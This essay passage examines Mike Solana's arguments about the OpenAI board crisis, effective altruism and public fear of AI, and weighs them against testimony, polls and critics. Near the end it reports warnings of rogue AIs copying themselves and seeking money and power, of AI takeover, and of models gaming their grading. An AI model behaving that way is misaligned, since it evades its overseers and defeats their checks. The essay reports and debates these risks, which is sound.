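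More testimony followed in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and doubts about whether the board could believe its chief executive, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati, who had tried to bring Altman back during the crisis, described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman answered in court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Newsday (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported.

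Whatever the truth about Altman, neither "bad texter" nor the claim that the directors acted to stop a demon has held up as a description of what worried them. Still, safety seems to have played some part. McCauley testified that the board's oversight was in doubt just when "the stakes" were about to rise. People who think a technology may be catastrophic will mind more than others if the man in charge of it misleads them.

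Solana's predictions were more accurate. He doubted that Altman would ever lose control again, and Altman was still chief executive when he testified in May 2026. Solana also expected "the AI safety wheels" to come off. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that the company disbanded two teams, one preparing for AGI and one working to keep AI under human control. Solana had been thinking at least partly of censorship, which was not those teams' main job, but he was right that power inside OpenAI had shifted away from the people he disliked.

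### Does the cult argument work?

According to Solana, effective altruists began with neglected but useful causes, then let the fear of extinction crowd out the rest. "The decels were born," he wrote. "Decel" covers belonging to a certain circle, believing that AGI may kill everyone, and wanting to slow AI down. Solana had evidence that Toner and McCauley belonged to the circle, and he treated it as evidence that they wanted a slowdown, which Toner denied. By 2024 he was also using the word for hostility to the rich. The label is too loose to explain why four particular people voted as they did.

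The larger problem is that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A medical student may accept germ theory because her teachers do and she wants their approval, but germs still cause disease. Solana could be right about every status game among the rationalists, and AGI could still be dangerous. To show that it isn't, he would have to find the mistake in their reasoning about machines, which he doesn't attempt in the OpenAI essay.

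The religious comparison is fairer as a complaint about how people treat evidence. As Solana mocks him in *Chaos*, Yudkowsky does sound like a prophet who changes the date but still predicts doom. He may still be right about the danger even if he is wrong about the timing.

The people who worry about extinction from AI don't all belong to one group. The New Atlantis cites a 2022 survey of experts in the field whose median answer was a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. It also notes that in May 2023 a group of researchers and chief executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman was one of them. Solana's explanation was that Altman needed effective altruists to build the company, "so off to church he went". That might explain Altman's position,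 but it is a poor explanation for academics who had no such company to build. Their agreement doesn't prove the fear correct, though.

Solana's argument contains a better one about how small groups make decisions. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, warning to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever had taken most of his evidence from Murati. He hadn't checked it with the other people it named because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He attributed the rush to the board's inexperience, and he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He wanted secrecy because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. But because of that secrecy, the four directors didn't hear from anyone who might have told them they were about to lose. Jaan Tallinn, who has given millions to organizations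 linked to effective altruism, said afterwards that the crisis had exposed the "fragility" of governance schemes that rest on the movement's good intentions.

Most of this would be true of any small, divided board, and two of the four directors were not the effective altruists Solana described. Effective altruism may have added a willingness to see the company go under. A director with a fortune in OpenAI shares would probably not have said what Toner said. Solana took this as proof that the structure was "absolutely bananas", but OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit because they did not think a single for-profit company should control superintelligence. They wanted a board that could put something above the share price, and the board they got used that power badly.

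### Cheering for Microsoft

The insults in the essay are often personal. Solana called Toner crazy and a "decel queen of darkness", and at one point described McCauley only as an actor's wife. Near the end, he also criticized his own side. He had shared the general fury at the board, but he thought the noise had left "curiously little room" for asking who designed the company's structure, or what it would mean for censorship and competition if Microsoft controlled a powerful and centralizing technology. He asked whether his side had become "our own cult, perhaps", since people who loved start-ups had spent days rooting for one of the largest corporations in the world.

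He then asked whether AI would have been better off with a "soul-crushing" corporation tied to the government than with a "well-meaning 'Rationalist' freak show". He answered "yeah, probably" and gave no reason. He could have argued that a corporation is predictable because it would protect its investment. That is an advantage over a board prepared to lose the company, but if the product is the danger, the same motive would keep the corporation selling it.

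OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on its new board, not the control he feared. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return and said he had been trying to stabilize OpenAI, while preparing to hire its staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Solana ends by asking, "But why were we cheering?" The question undermines his theory of the board, which was that status takes over where nobody has money at stake. The crowd that cheered for Microsoft included investors and founders with a great deal of money at stake in technology, and by his own account they had fallen into groupthink too.

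## How does he explain and answer public fear of AI?

In August 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, Wired ran Solana's essay "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology", which blamed novelists for the fear of technology. In 2026 he blamed journalists and influencers, and then the people who build AI.

### Blaming the novelists

In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *A Future Without Fear* (2014), Solana wrote that dystopia had once been "a literary niche within a niche", but that writers now destroyed mankind "with clockwork regularity", using nuclear weapons, rogue computers, nanotechnology and man-made viruses. He found their view of human nature even more disturbing than their view of machines. His example was Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, in which a father and son cross a ruined America among cannibals. He thought science fiction should chart what people are capable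 of and provide "a push toward good through the medium".

The novelist Neal Stephenson had made a similar complaint in 2011, when he wrote that America suffered from "innovation starvation" and partly blamed science fiction. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Dear Science Fiction Writers*, he feared that gloomy stories would inspire nobody to build the next great space vessel, and he launched the Hieroglyph Project to get writers to produce hopeful ones. Stephenson's claim is easier to believe than Solana's, because stories would need to inspire only the few people who might build the rocket, whereas Solana thought fiction had changed how the general public feels about technology.

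The science fiction writer David Brin mostly took Solana's side. In *Science Fiction and our Dreams of the Future*, Brin (2014) complained of a "plague of cheap dystopias". He read Solana as accepting that some dire warnings do good and objecting only to the excess, which is a milder position than the headline's order to stop writing dystopias. Naam (2014), in *Don't Diss Dystopias*, replied that warning tales matter as much as optimistic ones, and Vice also defended dystopias. On this defence, stories do change how people feel about technology, but fear is sometimes useful, as when *Nineteen Eighty-Four* gave readers a way to talk about surveillance.

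The New Atlantis objected that enthusiasm for technology already dominates the culture, which would mean Solana was answering a fear that hardly existed. This objection is only partly successful. People in 2014 were eagerly buying smartphones, but buying a phone is weak evidence of how someone feels about rogue computers.

None of this settles whether fiction causes the fear. Even if people who read dystopias are more afraid, frightened people may seek out frightening books, or a war or a recession may produce both the fear and the books. A better test would be to assign people at random a dark, hopeful or unrelated story and ask them weeks later about real technologies and the laws they would support. Even a clear result would only show the effect of a single story, not the effect of a decade of them, which was Solana's claim.

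The reaction to two resignation posts offers a rougher test of how far films explain public fear of AI. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Fortune (2026) called the two posts nearly identical and attributed the difference in views to reach and a more receptive political climate. Films about killer robots were just as available in 2024, so they cannot explain the jump by themselves. They may still shape how people picture the danger. In September 2026, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Siegler's *AI's "No Fate" Future* (2026) both used images from *Terminator 2*, though the Jacobin article dismisses the fear of extinction and Siegler partly shares it.

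Solana's remedy changed over time. In *Chaos* he found the hopeful *Her* as flawed as the frightening *Ex Machina*, which suggests he no longer thought a hopeful story was enough and also wanted a believable account of how a powerful technology would change everything else.

### The attack on Altman's home

The claim that frightening stories have consequences became much more serious in April 2026, when someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The Last Invention, a podcast about AI, dates the attack to 10 April and lists OpenAI's headquarters as also a target. The district attorney charged a Texas man with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies, according to a filing linked in the notes of the podcast It Could Happen Here. The notes also link to an essay on the reality of AI existential risk, from a Substack account in the accused man's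 name.

NonZero Newsletter collected statements from several people who quickly blamed the doomers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes against AI alarmism, read the suspect's Discord posts and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the doomers' ideas "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

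Pirate Wires recorded a podcast episode with the forecaster Nate Silver after the attack. Silver's opinions in that episode, and those of the people NonZero quoted, should not be attributed to Solana. Solana's signed work takes two positions. In 2014 he held writers responsible for the fear their stories spread, which is close to Lehane's complaint. But he also defended thoughtcrime to Peter Suderman and helped create a conference for it. The two positions are compatible if he argues that the doomers are wrong without asking them to be quiet.

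Lehane's argument is weak. The suspect's writing is evidence that he feared extinction, and that fear may well have given him a motive. But Yudkowsky and Soares's book was an immediate bestseller, and almost none of its readers have attacked anyone. A warning can also be true even if it inspires a crime. If someone burns down a factory because it is poisoning a river, the crime doesn't show that the water was safe. A rule against spreading the idea would also have applied to Lehane's boss, Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI.

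People can also want strict limits on AI, or even a complete halt, and still reject violence. In *Chaos*, Solana suggested that a few "ground floor norms" might be worth having, which is far less than a halt.

### Journalists, influencers and everyone else

On 28 August 2026 Solana wrote on X that journalists and influencers had built an anti-AI movement on "aesthetic concerns and misinformation", while ordinary Americans were using chatbots. A post is weaker evidence of his considered views than an essay, but this one fits his long-standing quarrel with the press.

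He was right that a great many Americans use chatbots, but that doesn't show they are content with AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterm elections. People can use AI and still want it to slow down, just as most drivers support speed limits. An office worker may use a chatbot every day because the boss expects it, or because everyone else in the office does.

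The poll is an imperfect test of Solana's post. AP-NORC published it after Coxon's resignation, so it may reflect some alarm that did not exist in August. The majority who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a ban or expect extinction, and a poll cannot show who persuaded them. Solana could reply that the journalists' campaign had worked, but then he could no longer contrast the campaigners with ordinary Americans, most of whom would now agree with them at least that AI is moving too fast.

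In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) gives an account close to Solana's, arguing that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. But that same week, the technology writer Siegler wrote that the fear was "going mainstream" and that his family kept messaging him about it. His family is a small sample, but Solana says people like them were busy with their chatbots.

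The phrase "aesthetic concerns" also covers more than taste. In May 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who collects writing about AI, quoted the journalist Jason Koebler on AI "slop", the mass-produced text and pictures that fill the internet. Koebler's examples included people selling summaries of real books as the books themselves, and readers giving heartfelt advice to an account run by a marketing firm. Someone who pays for a fake book loses money even if it is well written. Solana himself raised an aesthetic concern about AI in *Demonic*, where he worried that free images would freeze the culture.

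Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a different explanation twelve days before Solana's post, in remarks that Willison also reproduced. Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from people like him were the main cause. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" because people had suspected companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and AI was only the latest reason. Both explanations are convenient for the men who offer them, since Amodei's clears him of blame for frightening people, while Solana blames the press for a hostility that his employer's companies may have earned. Amodei's has the advantage of explaining why people who have never read an essay about AI distrust it.

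Amodei also disagrees with the Solana of 2014 about the remedy. He doubted that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would win people back, since most of them now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or a trick. Meta tried something like one in July and met a backlash. Its video used the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers" over scenes of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children. A marketing expert told Fortune that the people in the video were having a great time but that Meta was "not really responding to what the fundamental issue is". The backlash suggests that optimism won't reassure people if it ignores what they are afraid of, but it doesn't refute Solana, who had asked for good novels and was rude about technology marketing in 2022.

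### The "miracle engine"

Eleven days after the August post, the loudest warnings came from inside the AI companies. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced Coxon's post a week later, when it had 169 million views. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job", but this leaves out the rest of Coxon's three years. Days later, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development, and Franzen reported his warning that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

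A complaint about journalists could not explain any of this. In October, Solana argued instead on X that the people who fear extinction also believe they are building a "miracle engine".

This is a fair description of some of them. Amodei is the clearest case, since he has promised an "Age of Miracles" while issuing some of the most alarming warnings. Torres (2026), who takes the danger seriously, attacks him for it in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*. But plenty of people who fear extinction aren't building AI. Soares, a former Google engineer, is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop. He expects AI to be enormously powerful and the result to be terrible. He told Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that he had stopped saving for retirement, and he thinks humanity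 more likely than not has less than ten years left.

There is no contradiction in that, because how much a machine can do and what it will do are separate questions. Yudkowsky and Soares separate them in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that developers will probably succeed in making very powerful AI, that current methods give people little control over the future it steers towards, and that most of the possible futures are bad. A reader can dispute any of these steps, but pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares believe in powerful AI doesn't rebut their argument, because it starts from that belief.

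A person can also expect miracles and fear extinction without contradiction. Someone might give AI a 60% chance of curing most diseases, a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a 30% chance of something in between. An older Astral Codex Ten post, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, put the chance of catastrophe at about 33% and listed other people's estimates, which ranged from 2% to over 90%. Most of those people thought survival was at least as likely as not. Coxon's word "gambling" also implies that there is something to win. He objected that the companies are staking other people's lives on it.

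Solana may have meant that belief in the miracle makes the fear suspect. Jacobin makes a similar argument from the left, that anyone who warns a product could destroy humanity is also advertising how powerful it is, and that the warnings haven't hurt business. That is a good reason to be wary when the warning comes from a chief executive. The argument is weaker against someone who has just resigned, and hardly applies to Soares, who is selling only a book that asks people to stop. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* draws a harsher conclusion from the same facts, and its title challenges Amodei better than anything about miracle engines. If he believes his own warnings, he should explain to the public why he continues to build. The usual explanation is that others would build it anyway, with less care, which doesn't depend on expecting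 things to go well.

The argument would be stronger if it attacked the belief, shared by the hopeful and the fearful, that AI will become very powerful. If that belief is wrong, neither the miracles nor the extinction will happen. Doubting it was reasonable in early 2023 but much harder by November 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof doesn't show that AI will take over, but it makes it difficult to dismiss talk of powerful AI as the fantasy of people who think too highly of their work. It would be hard for Solana to dismiss such talk anyway, because he predicted in *Chaos* that AGI would find uses in every field.

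Some of the warnings that autumn did not involve miracles. Joshua Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI for nine years, wrote in September that rogue AIs would copy themselves across the internet, try to get money and power, and become a lasting part of the online world. He was describing a nuisance, perhaps a very dangerous one, rather than a paradise or the end of humanity.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the lectures, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. To answer him, Solana would have to explain why more capable models will stop gaming their tests, or why it won't matter if they don't. Christiano's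 hopes for AI in medicine don't bear on either question.
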